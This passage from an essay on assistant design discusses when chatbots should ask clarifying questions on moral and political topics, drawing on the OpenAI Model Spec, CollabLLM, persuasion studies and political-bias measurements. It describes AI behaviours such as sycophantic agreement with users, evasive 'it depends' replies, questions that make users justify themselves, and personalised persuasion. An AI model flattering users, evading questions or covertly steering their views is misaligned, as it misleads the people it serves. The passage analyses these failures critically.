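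In web search, a clarifying question doesn't usually hold up the results. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) studied panes that show a question and several clickable answers on the same page as the ordinary results. The panes' effect on satisfaction was hard to measure, because a user who ignored one might have found what she wanted elsewhere on the page. The researchers looked for signs of dissatisfaction and left a full study of satisfaction for later. They thought the panes were promising for exploratory searches, in which people are still working out what they want to know. Many people who ask abstract moral questions are in that position, and an assistant could offer them choices too, such as "Are you deciding what to do, or thinking about the issue in general?"

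### A model trained to collaborate

*CollabLLM* (2025) tested whether a model can learn to involve users without wasting their time. The researchers trained a language model to improve the outcome of the whole conversation, not just its next reply. They then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to work on a piece of writing with an assistant. Each person got one of three assistants at random, without knowing which: the trained model, the ordinary model it was based on, or a "proactive" version, which was the ordinary model with instructions to take more initiative.

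People who used the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those with the ordinary model and 15.6% less than those with the proactive version, which implies that the proactive version took about 6% longer than the ordinary one. Telling a model to be more forthcoming therefore seems to have slowed people down, while training it to be forthcoming saved time. One participant complained about having to repeat information.

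Users also found the trained model more engaging, with 63.8% rating it highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the ordinary model. Participants rated their assistant every three turns, and ratings of both the trained and the proactive models rose as the conversation went on. This suggests that people may not see the point of an assistant's questions until they see what it does with the answers. A user with a moral question may leave after one reply, before seeing any benefit.

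It's also easier to tell whether a draft has improved than whether moral advice has. People rated sycophantic advice highly in the experiments described earlier, so an engaging conversation about a lie could still end with bad advice. *CollabLLM* shows that asking doesn't have to make a conversation longer, because a good early question can prevent several corrections. An assistant can therefore avoid burdening people by asking only one or two specific questions, and only when the replies would change its advice.

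### Intimate facts and other people's secrets

Moral problems often involve facts that people would hesitate to tell a stranger. The man who hid his savings might have to mention his finances, his daughter's illness and his friend's gambling to explain his lie. The woman whose father has asked her to help him die may be describing a plan to commit a crime. The daughter, the friend and the father haven't agreed to have these facts shared, and may never find out that they were.

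Companies can keep and use what users type after a conversation ends. ChatGPT's memory can carry facts from one chat into another. OpenAI says in its *Model Spec* that it uses automated monitoring to find possible violations of its usage policies. After a person has reviewed a case, the company may report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the authorities. Companies can also analyse past chats. Anthropic's study of personal guidance, for example, drew on a sample of a million conversations. How long a company keeps a conversation, and whether it can train new models on it, depends on the company, the account type and the user's settings. An upset user is unlikely to check any of this before answering a question like "What happened?"

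OpenAI's privacy rule limits what the assistant may reveal about other people, so it may give out a mayor's office number but not her personal one. The rule doesn't cover what the assistant may ask a user about her family. When a user uploads a directory of former students and wants the names and phone numbers in a spreadsheet, OpenAI has the assistant assume that the user has the right to share them. That assumption makes little sense when a mother asks whether she may look at her teenage son's messages to his friends, because she is unsure of her right to see them. If the assistant asks "What have you seen that worries you?", she may paste the messages into the chat. The company would then have a copy of them, and the assistant would have encouraged the intrusion she was unsure about.

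A narrower question avoids most of this. "Has an adult he doesn't know been contacting him?" can be answered in one word, and the assistant can add that it doesn't need names or the messages themselves. But a narrow question may miss a danger the assistant didn't think of, such as threats from a classmate. An assistant could reasonably start with the narrow question and ask for more only if the reply suggests that the child is at risk.

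A conditional answer requires even less information from the mother. If the assistant says that contact from an adult stranger would justify looking, she can compare this with what she knows without telling the assistant anything. The calculations in the parent's case left out this advantage over asking. If the mother would be distressed to learn that a company had kept her son's messages, that distress is another drawback of asking.

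### Remembering instead of asking

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may not need to ask. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) reports a small study in which 19 people each spent about an hour and a half on coding, or on a mixture of writing, mathematics and coding. They completed three sessions with an ordinary agent and three with an agent that had memory. With memory, conversations took fewer turns as the sessions went on, and people became more confident and satisfied. They also found the agent better at keeping to their preferences.

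The agent was remembering how people like to work, which few of them would mind. Memories of an affair or illness are more sensitive, and OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the Spec tries to account for this. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several of the new examples. If a user who runs a restaurant group wants a marketing plan, the model should use the names of her three restaurants from earlier chats without asking again. But if she has told ChatGPT privately that she is pregnant and wants an email to colleagues about changing the restaurant for a meal, the email should mention only dietary restrictions. The model should also protect her friends' secrets. It can suggest ramen and mini-golf for the birthday of her friend Leo, who recently stopped drinking, but it shouldn't mention his sobriety in the invitation.

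These examples concern messages that other people will read. When a user asks a moral question, only she will see the reply, so it can't reveal Leo's secret to anyone new, but a remembered fact could change the verdict without her noticing. She might ask whether it is wrong to lie to a friend with her sister's marriage in mind, while the assistant adjusts its answer to a lie she told Leo last month. Clubic reports that OpenAI thinks users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation. To meet that standard, the assistant would have to tell her which memory it had used.

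Accounts of the revision differ on whether the model should tell the user what it is relying on. Thezvi takes the guidance to mean that the model should work remembered information in silently or naturally where possible, but in the job-offers example that Infobae reported, the model has to state its assumption. Silence is harmless when the assistant remembers the name of a restaurant, but stating the assumption is safer with a moral question, because a memory may be out of date or about the wrong person, and the user can't correct it without knowing the assistant relied on it.

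Unlike relying on memory, asking also lets the user refuse to answer or say that the case isn't hers. Memory saves her the effort of answering, but it reuses something she may have disclosed for another purpose. If the fact is sensitive, the assistant can avoid both problems with a general answer that happens to cover her case, like the one suggested earlier for the boy with trouble at school.

### Asking to help and asking to judge

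Paternalism means overriding or second-guessing someone's choices for that person's own supposed good. In a passage from the revised Spec quoted by thezvi, OpenAI warns of this danger in a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A clarifying question can protect against paternalism by letting the user explain what she wants before the assistant guesses. But it can also be paternalistic if the assistant makes her prove she has a good enough reason to hear the answer.

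In the October 2025 version of the Spec, a root-level rule forbids the assistant from asking users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The assistant should give the formula and the result, with a short note about safety, and should not ask whether she intends to build the bomb.

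The assistant should still consider any intent the user reveals unprompted. If she writes that she is building the bomb and wants to buy enough explosives, it should refuse to calculate the volume, even though the formula is in school textbooks. It also shouldn't refuse and then give her the volume of an ordinary sphere, because that would still help her.

A user's intent can matter when they volunteer it and still not be worth asking about, because someone who intends to build a bomb can deny it and the assistant can't check. The question would catch only people who are honest or careless, and everyone else would have to answer an accusation. *Our approach to the model spec* gives a related reason for having models follow a chain of command. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a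 very broad level". An assistant that decided who deserved an answer would be doing something similar on a smaller scale.

Assistants have little reason to refuse most abstract value questions, so the rule seldom applies to them directly, but the distinction behind it is still useful. Asking a parent "How old is the child?" helps the assistant give her a better answer, while "Why do you want to know?" sounds like a test she could fail. OpenAI similarly says that an assistant asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it, and should not begin with ethical questions for the user to consider, as though she had to justify starting the company.

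A question asked to clarify the answer can also reveal a reason to refuse help. Suppose someone asks whether it is wrong to read a teenager's private messages, and the assistant asks how he knows her, perhaps only to find out whether he is a parent or a teacher. If he replies that he coaches her football team and wants to get into her phone without her parents finding out, the assistant should refuse to help him do it. It didn't ask in order to decide whether to refuse, so it has kept to the rule against doing that, but the coach may feel that it trapped him. The assistant could have reduced this problem by first saying that hardly anyone except a parent with a serious reason has a right to read a child's messages secretly. The coach would then have had his answer before he said who he was.

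A question can also respect a choice the user made earlier. In one of the revised Spec's examples, a user has told the model not to let her order sweets on impulse. When she later wants a chocolate cake, the model should check with her and order it if she confirms the exception. As Clubic notes, it shouldn't ask anything if she orders cupcakes for her child's class. Thezvi would go further and let users make such rules harder for themselves to undo. In either case, the user sets the restriction, not the model. Similarly, someone who has told an assistant to challenge her whenever she makes excuses has little reason to object if it asks what her friend lost because of a lie.

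### When a general question sounds like a confession

A novelist might ask, "Could a good person be right to poison a violent husband?" If the assistant replies, "Are you safe? Has he hurt you?", it mistakes a question about a character for a confession. A student writing about honesty has a milder version of this problem when she asks about lying and the assistant asks what she lied about. Both have to explain themselves before they get any help. The novelist may also start every later question with "I'm writing a book", but anybody can type that, so the phrase would be worthless as evidence.

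The opposite mistake, missing a real danger, would be much worse. A woman in danger might ask about a character in a story because she can't bring herself to talk about her husband. OpenAI wants the assistant to respond to indirect signs of danger, such as a user writing that they have lost their job, can't pay the rent and want to know where to buy rope. The approved reply expresses concern and suggests contacting a crisis line without first asking what the rope is for.

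In that example, the lost job and the unpaid rent make the request alarming. The novelist has said nothing about her own life, so there is less evidence of danger, but the possible harm is just as serious. The assistant could discuss the character's choice and then add, "If any of this is close to your own situation, a domestic violence service can help you get out safely, and you can talk to me about it too." The novelist could read this in a few seconds, and a woman in danger would get useful information without having to admit anything.

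The same approach works for less serious matters. The assistant can answer the student's question about lying and then offer to help with a particular case. Asking "What did you lie about?" would assume that she lied, when she might equally have been lied to.

### Fighting the hypothetical

An assistant can also use requests for facts to evade an uncomfortable question that it could answer, while appearing to engage with it. Philosophers and their readers have long complained about a version of this in discussions of thought experiments. GreaterWrong's *Hypotheticals*, a list of LessWrong posts, includes TimS's *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* (2012). "Fighting the hypothetical" means disputing the details of an imaginary case instead of answering the question about it.

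Scott Alexander's *The Least Convenient Possible World* (2009), the best-known treatment on that list, discusses a doctor with ten patients who will die without new organs. A healthy traveller arrives whose organs could save them all, and the doctor must decide whether to kill him. Someone answered that the doctor shouldn't, because the organs would probably not be compatible with the patients. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether the person thought it wrong to kill one person to save ten. Alexander therefore asked what the doctor should do in the least convenient possible world, where everybody's organs were compatible.

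LessWrong Wiki's *Least convenient possible world* describes a technique for enforcing intellectual honesty. A person arguing against an idea assumes that every detail favours it, then checks whether she still objects. If she does, she has found her real reason. If not, her objection may have been an excuse to avoid a hard choice. She is also less tempted to believe a convenient fact if she knows it won't get her out of the choice.

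The technique has limits. In a real hospital, it would be sensible to ask whether the traveller is willing to donate anything, or whether the ten patients would agree to draw lots so that one could save the other nine. Amy looked for options like these when she answered the Heinz dilemma in Gilligan's interviews. Someone who always imagines such options away may become worse at finding them. Details that don't matter to a single case can also matter to a rule. If doctors killed travellers whenever doing so would save more lives, sick people would be afraid to go to hospital. A story about one secret killing leaves out this reason against the practice.

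An abstract question such as "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?" leaves the facts open, so an assistant can ask about them without disputing the user's premises. It would be disputing them if the user had already specified the facts, as in the earlier example of a lie to a dying friend that nobody would ever discover.

An assistant can also apply Alexander's technique to its own questions. Before asking the man why he lied, it can imagine the answer that would make him hardest to judge: he needed the money for his daughter, but he could have refused the loan honestly, and his friend lost her flat. If the assistant would have something to say about that case, it can probably say much of it now. If it would only ask for more details, it may be avoiding the judgement.

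### Three tests for evasion

A user can't see why an assistant asked a question, and the assistant's own explanation may be unreliable. The user can more easily check what the assistant asks and what it does with the reply.

The most basic test is whether any plausible reply would change the answer. Asking a teenager's age passes, because a parent has more reason to supervise a 13-year-old than a 17-year-old, but asking the brand of his phone does not. The "answer" should include everything the user might act on, including information and safety advice, so asking the dying man's daughter which country she lives in passes even if the assistant takes no position on euthanasia. If the assistant asked how ill her father was but would give the same survey of opinions whatever she replied, it would only be pretending to be interested.

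Even a useful question can become an evasion if the assistant doesn't give an answer once it has the facts. Suppose the man explains what the savings were for, what he told his friend and what happened to her. If the assistant then replies that honesty is complicated and only he can decide, it has made him answer its questions for nothing. An assistant may have a good reason not to give a verdict, as in OpenAI's break-up example, where the aim is to help the user think. It should then tell the user that it won't give one before she shares anything private, even though she might be glad to think aloud.

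An assistant can also evade a question by asking one relevant question after another and never answering. In Pyatkin and colleagues' system, the first two questions usually brought out the most important facts. If an assistant is still asking questions about an everyday moral problem after three or four replies, it should give a provisional answer and explain what remains uncertain.

The third test compares topics that raise similar problems. OpenAI requires the assistant to use the same reasoning and standards in similar situations. In its example, two identical proofs must get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. Likewise, an assistant should treat a father who asks about his daughter's messages the same way it treats a mother who asks about her son's. If it questions the father about his motives but answers the mother without questioning hers, a need for facts doesn't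 fully explain the difference.

This test needs many replies on comparable topics, since one conversation can't reveal a pattern. An assistant may ask more about lying than about torture for fun because the rule against lying has more exceptions. It would look evasive if it answered directly about lying to a friend but asked for context whenever a question about lying mentioned AI companies.

### "It depends"

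An assistant can also evade a question without asking anything, by replying "It depends on the situation" and not saying which facts would change the answer. Even a user who knows all the facts of her own case learns nothing from that reply.

| Reply to "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?" | Names a fact that would change the answer? | Gives an answer once the fact is known? |
|---|---|---|
| "It depends on the situation." | No | No |
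| "It depends on your values and what you think friendship requires." | Only vaguely | No |
| "It depends on whether your friend will rely on what you said." | Yes | Not yet |
| "If your friend will make plans because of it, yes. If it hides a surprise party, no." | Yes | Yes |

The third reply is nearly a conditional answer, but the user has to guess how reliance affects the verdict. The last reply covers only two cases, but it is much more useful than the first and hardly longer. A researcher could check whether an assistant treats topics equally by counting how often, on each topic, it says "it depends" without naming a condition.

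Product changes could remove good forms of "it depends" along with bad ones, just as they could with invitations that begin "If you want…". In March 2026 OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Cutting the condition about reliance would do harm, even though "it depends on the situation" could safely go.

### Answering first and then inviting details

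A common compromise is to answer the general question and then invite the user to add details. This meets several of the complaints. The student and the novelist get their answers, and nobody has to disclose anything first. Users also have little reason to suspect that the assistant is deciding whether they deserve help, because it has already helped them. Clarification panes in web search have a similar advantage, since users can ignore the question and read the results.

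Whether the compromise works depends on the wording of the invitation. "Let me know if you'd like to discuss this further" places almost no burden on a parent, but it doesn't tell her which facts would matter. It may also serve only to keep her talking, like the teaser endings that OpenAI tried to reduce. A better ending would be: "The answer could change if an adult stranger is contacting him or he has talked about hurting himself. If either is true, you can tell me as much as you're comfortable sharing." She then knows what to look for even if she never replies, and she can give the important fact without the whole story.

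But this order can make her less willing to reply. A mother who has already read her son's messages may feel condemned by "Usually this is wrong" and close the chat without mentioning the man who frightened her into looking. Starting with the exception might help: "Parents sometimes have good reason to do this, mainly when a child is in danger. Without such a reason, it's usually wrong." The verdict is the same, but she has less reason to be defensive before she reaches the invitation.

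Answering first is also unsuitable when a general answer could do serious harm before the user adds any facts. If the assistant tells the dying man's daughter that helping someone to die can be compassionate, she might act on that without reading the next sentence about the law, so the legal warning has to come first.

Invitations also make replies longer. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-6's chat replies more concise for people on its free and cheapest plans (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). An invitation at the end of every reply would work against that, and users would soon learn to skip it. The assistant should therefore leave it out when no likely detail would change the answer, as when a user asks whether cruelty for fun is wrong. If a user ignores an invitation and asks something else, the assistant should not repeat it unless she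 mentions a new sign of danger, because repeating it would pressure her to disclose something she has chosen not to discuss.

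## Do political questions call for a different rule?

A voter who asks "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" has few of the facts needed to answer, but most of them are public, and an assistant can look them up once it knows which policy she means. A parent who asks about her son's messages, by contrast, is the only person who can say what has frightened her.

### Facts about the policy and facts about the user

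"The wealthy" can mean people with high incomes or people who own a lot, and a government can tax either group. Suppose a man owns £10 million of shares that pay him £400,000 a year. Raising his income tax by five percentage points would cost him £20,000 a year. An annual 2% tax on everything he owns would cost him £200,000, half of what his shares pay. Both policies increase taxes on the wealthy, but somebody could easily support the first and oppose the second. The country matters too, because a top rate of 25% leaves more room for an increase than one of 60%, and the rich can leave some countries more easily than others.

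These are facts about the policy, and they are the same whoever asks. The user's income is a fact about her. The assistant can use it to work out whether she would gain or lose from the tax, but not whether the tax is fair, because its fairness doesn't depend on who is asking.

| The user's question | Facts about the policy | Facts about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Should taxes be increased on the wealthy? | Which tax, what rate, which country, what the money would pay for | Her income, her party |
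| Should euthanasia be legal? | Who would qualify, who would give the drug, what safeguards | Her religion, a relative's illness |
| Do you believe in affirmative action? | University places, jobs or contracts; a fixed quota or a slight preference | Her race, whether a university has turned her down |

Some facts about the user are still useful. Her country usually shows which tax system she means. Her income matters if she also wants to know whether she would pay more tax, which is a factual question about her own finances. A relative's illness matters if she is deciding whether to help him die, but not if she is deciding how to vote on assisted dying.

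Her values affect the verdict too, but the assistant doesn't have to ask about her politics. It can tell every user, "If you think people should pay according to what they can afford, that favours a higher rate. If you think they have a strong right to keep what they earn, the government needs a better reason for raising it."

### Agreement that disappears in particular cases

The best reason to make a political question more specific is that people who agree on a principle often disagree about what follows from it. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, found this in Tallahassee and Ann Arbor. According to *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, they asked people about democratic ideals first as abstract principles and then as specific applications. People agreed almost unanimously on the principles but were divided over the applications. Two small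 cities in 1960 can't represent the whole United States, then or now, but the result challenged a common belief that Americans were firmly united on the rules of democracy.

Support for such principles can also be high without being unanimous. In a poll by UMass Lowell, 78% of American adults believed in free speech for all, whatever their views, and 75% agreed that a majority vote should choose public officials. Only 62% agreed that people in the minority should be free to try to win majority support. Most of the others were uncertain, and 10% disagreed. The figures don't show how many of the 78% would still support free speech for a speaker they hated.

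If a user asks "Should everyone have free speech?" and the assistant says yes, it probably tells her something she already believes. She may learn more from hearing where supporters of free speech disagree, for example about a march past a mosque or a teacher who insults her pupils' religion online. The assistant can describe these cases in its answer without asking which one she had in mind.

### Can a specific question favour one side?

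Making a question specific may not be politically neutral. Americans tend to sound more conservative when they describe themselves in general terms than when they say what the government should do. Free and Cantril first reported this mismatch in 1967. Political Wire's *Many Conservatives Are Actually Liberals* (2014) reports that the political scientists Christopher Ellis and James Stimson later gathered 7,000 survey questions, going back to 1956, about whether the government should do more, less or the same in various areas. Liberal answers were more common than conservative ones on average and in nearly every year. Yet for 70 years, Americans had called themselves conservative far more often than liberal.

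Pew Research Center found a similar pattern when it grouped people by their views on issues. Liberals were the largest ideological group, at 18% of the population, although people who called themselves conservative outnumbered those who called themselves liberal by about two to one.

People who call themselves conservative but hold liberal opinions aren't necessarily contradicting themselves. Many Americans associate "conservative" with religion, according to the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2010). A churchgoer who calls herself conservative for that reason can consistently want the government to spend more on schools. But when Claassen, Tucker and Smith (2015), in *Ideological Labels in America*, compared people's positions on 14 issues with the labels they gave those positions, they found that more than 30% of Americans were "conflicted" conservatives. The religious meaning of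 the word therefore probably doesn't fully explain the mismatch.

If an assistant responds to "Should the government do less?" by asking "Which programmes would you cut?", it might therefore steer Americans to the left. A user who likes the idea of a smaller government may think about schools, roads and pensions and find that she doesn't want to cut any of them. She may have discovered what she really thinks, but the assistant has reminded her only of what the programmes provide, not of what they cost. If it had asked "Which taxes would you raise to pay for them?", she might have moved the other way.

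Moving to specific cases can help either the left or the right. Someone who supports free speech in general may want to silence a particular speaker, and that speaker could belong to either side. The choice of example matters at least as much as the move from general to specific. A wealth tax will sound reasonable if the assistant's example is a billionaire's yacht, and cruel if it is a family farm that the children must sell to pay the bill. Both cases could be real, so the assistant should use both or neither, and say which is more common if it knows.

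These surveys compare answers to different questions, but they don't show that people change their opinions when an assistant asks them to be specific. The risk of steering is therefore a plausible inference and not a finding. The assistant can reduce it by asking only which policy the user means. "Do you mean a tax on income or on property?" favors neither side, unlike "Do you mean the billionaires who pay almost nothing?"

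### Does personal information make an assistant more persuasive?

An assistant that asks a user about her age, job and political party could use her answers to choose arguments that will persuade her. Researchers have tested whether tailoring arguments this way makes a model more persuasive, with mixed results.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 short online debates involving 900 people. Each person debated either another person or GPT-4 on a US political or social issue, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

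When GPT-4 had personal information and its human opponent did not, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of the comparisons where the two were not tied. Human opponents were not measurably more persuasive when given the same information.

The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive with information about its opponents than without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The best estimate is still that the information raised the odds of greater agreement by 48.7%, but the plausible range runs from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise. The experiment was too small to tell whether GPT-4 won because it had this information or simply because it argued well.

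A much larger set of experiments suggests that information about a person makes a model only slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models, which were instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model the person's initial level of agreement and their explanation for it. In others, they had also trained the model on personal data, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, these methods moved people by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than one point. By comparison, the total effect of a conversation with one of the most capable models was roughly 9 to 12 points.

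*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites further evidence on both sides. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote messages using up to nine facts about each reader, and on average they worked no better than a good message written for everybody. In another, GPT-4 discussed people's own conspiracy beliefs with them and reduced those beliefs by about 21%, with effects that lasted at least two months. Answering a belief that someone has explained may work better than guessing what will appeal to people of their age and sex, although the models in Hackenburg's experiments gained little even from people's own explanations.

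Hackenburg and colleagues found that facts were more persuasive than personal details. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. So an assistant that never asks about the user can still mislead her by giving her many claims in favour of one side, some of them false.

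Asking a question may also give an assistant more influence over the user, because it starts a conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and more than a third of the effect of its conversations remained a month later. The models were being used to persuade people, so these figures don't apply to an assistant meant to be balanced. But if an assistant leans to one side without its makers noticing, it will probably influence a user more over several replies than in one. That is a reason to answer a political question in a single reply where possible.

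### Taxes and affirmative action in the Model Spec

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Spec includes the question about taxing the wealthy among its examples. In the approved reply, the assistant says that higher taxes could pay for healthcare, education and infrastructure, and that some people think them fairer because the wealthy can afford more. It then says that higher taxes could discourage investment or lead the wealthy to move their money abroad, and concludes that the decision involves revenue, economic effects and ideas about fairness.

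The reply is balanced, and the user gets it without having to answer a question. But it mentions no country, rate or type of tax, so it would be little help to a voter deciding on a particular tax. The arguments about investment and moving abroad depend heavily on those details. The assistant could keep the same balance and add, "These effects differ a lot between taxes on income and taxes on wealth. If you tell me which country and proposal you're thinking of, I can say what the evidence shows." The assistant would be asking the voter about the policy, and her reply would improve the answer.

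OpenAI approves two replies to the question "Do you believe in affirmative action?" In one, the assistant says it has no opinions on the subject but can present various perspectives, then asks, "Why do you ask?" In the other, it summarises what supporters and critics think and asks for the user's view.

Librarians learned to avoid questions like "Why do you ask?", and this one is worse than most because affirmative action concerns race and the user may think the assistant wants to know hers. She also has to reply before she gets any of the perspectives. It would be better to ask whether she means university admissions, jobs or government contracts, because the laws and arguments differ between them. The second reply is better because it gives her the main arguments first. It then asks "What's your take on it?", which is friendly, but her answer would tell the assistant which side she is on,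 and models tend to agree with their users.

Under OpenAI's rules, if a user states her position, the assistant may ask why she holds it or show that it understands, but it should not change its stance just to agree with her. OpenAI also forbids the assistant to steer the user towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or by leaving out some viewpoints. In ChatGPT, personalisation must not override any principle above the "guideline" level, and objectivity is one of those principles. An assistant that remembers a user's party should therefore still give her a balanced answer on taxes unless she explicitly asks for something else.

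Outside ChatGPT, the same question can get a different answer. A company that builds its own service on an OpenAI model can tell the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI approves of the model replying "No" and arguing against the policy. OpenAI admits that the user may not know about the instruction. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises not to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT through system messages, the instructions it adds to a conversation itself. This promise doesn't cover people who use another company's service.

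### How even-handed are the models?

Anthropic's standard, set out in *Claude's Constitution*, is similar. The company wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms, make the best case for most viewpoints if asked, and generally keep its political opinions to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do. Companies that use Claude can change some of this, for instance by having it provide one-sided arguments for debate practice.

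It is hard to measure whether a model meets such a standard. Many early researchers made models choose from a list of answers to a political quiz. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) showed that models answered differently when they could reply freely, and that their forced choices varied with the method used to force them. A quiz result is therefore weak evidence of what a model will tell a user who asks it to explain a tax.

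Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses more realistic requests. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally detailed, helpful and well supported. A model scored low if it wrote three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

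| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The differences among the top four are too small to mean much. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the grader, but GPT-5 agreed with that grader's judgements of even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. More seriously, Claude ran with Anthropic's usual background instructions, including one to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect that. The test also concentrated on US politics and graded only one reply at a time. The companies have since released newer models, which may score differently.

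Even models with high scores acknowledged opposing views in fewer than half of their replies. Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, in 46% of replies, and Grok 4 did so in 34%. This isn't necessarily a fault, because many of the prompts asked for a persuasive essay or an argument for one side. A model can be fair by arguing equally well for whichever side the user requests.

Anthropic varied which side the request took but not who the user was, so the test doesn't show whether a model gives different people different answers to the same question. Researchers could adapt it by sending a model the tax question several times, with the user first mentioning a different personal detail that is irrelevant to the policy. The user might be a nurse who rents her flat in one conversation and the owner of a building company in another. Graders would then compare which arguments came first, how many each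 side got and how well the model supported them. They should also count how often the model asked "Why do you ask?", since it could give everyone the same arguments but make only users on one side explain themselves.

### The same question, whoever asks

Suppose an assistant remembers that one user calls herself conservative and another belongs to a trade union. Both ask whether taxes on the wealthy should increase. The assistant begins its reply to the conservative with investors moving their money abroad, and its reply to the union member with underfunded hospitals. Everything it says may be true, but each user gets a reason to keep her opinion and probably thinks she has read a neutral summary. If the two later argue about the tax, each may believe that the assistant supports her.

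The assistant may also have guessed wrong about what the first user thinks. The Monkey Cage reports that only 51% of the "conflicted" conservatives whom Ellis and Stimson identified backed George W. Bush in 2000. A woman who calls herself conservative could easily favour higher taxes on the rich, and an answer written for a typical conservative would then fit her worse than one written for everybody.

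Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to choose the best way to respond to all of them, so that the reply is more like a policy than a single decision. Anthropic introduces this exercise for requests that a few people might misuse, but it also suits political questions. If 1,000 people ask about taxing the wealthy, they will include students, landlords, nurses and the wealthy themselves. A reply that sets out the main arguments and the facts they depend on is useful to nearly all of them.

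An assistant can adapt what it says to the user, as good teachers and advisers do, as long as the arguments and the evidence stay the same. It can explain inflation to a teenager in simpler words than it uses with an economist. If the owner of a building company asks what a tax would cost him, it can work that out. Users in Norway and Texas should get different facts about the taxes they already pay, because they live under different policies.

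Users can also ask for a one-sided answer. OpenAI wants the assistant to argue for taxes when someone writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." This is consistent with equal treatment if someone who writes "Taxes are good. Change my mind" gets equally strong arguments against taxes. The answers differ because the requests differ, and the assistant doesn't have to guess anyone's politics.

Giving everyone the same answer doesn't make it fair, since an assistant could give millions of people the same biased answer. Reversing the question can help reveal bias. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, and the approved reply begins "Absolutely!" OpenAI rejects a reply that uses the question to urge critical reflection on the nation's history. This seems right for a user who wants reassurance about a holiday. But the assistant should be just as ready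 to reassure someone who asks whether it is OK *not* to celebrate, without asking what she has against the country.

Asking first still makes sense when the assistant can't tell which policy the user means. If she asks "Should I vote for Proposition 4?", several places may have a Proposition 4 on the ballot, and an answer about the wrong one would be useless. The assistant needs to know where she votes and perhaps the year, but not how she voted last time.
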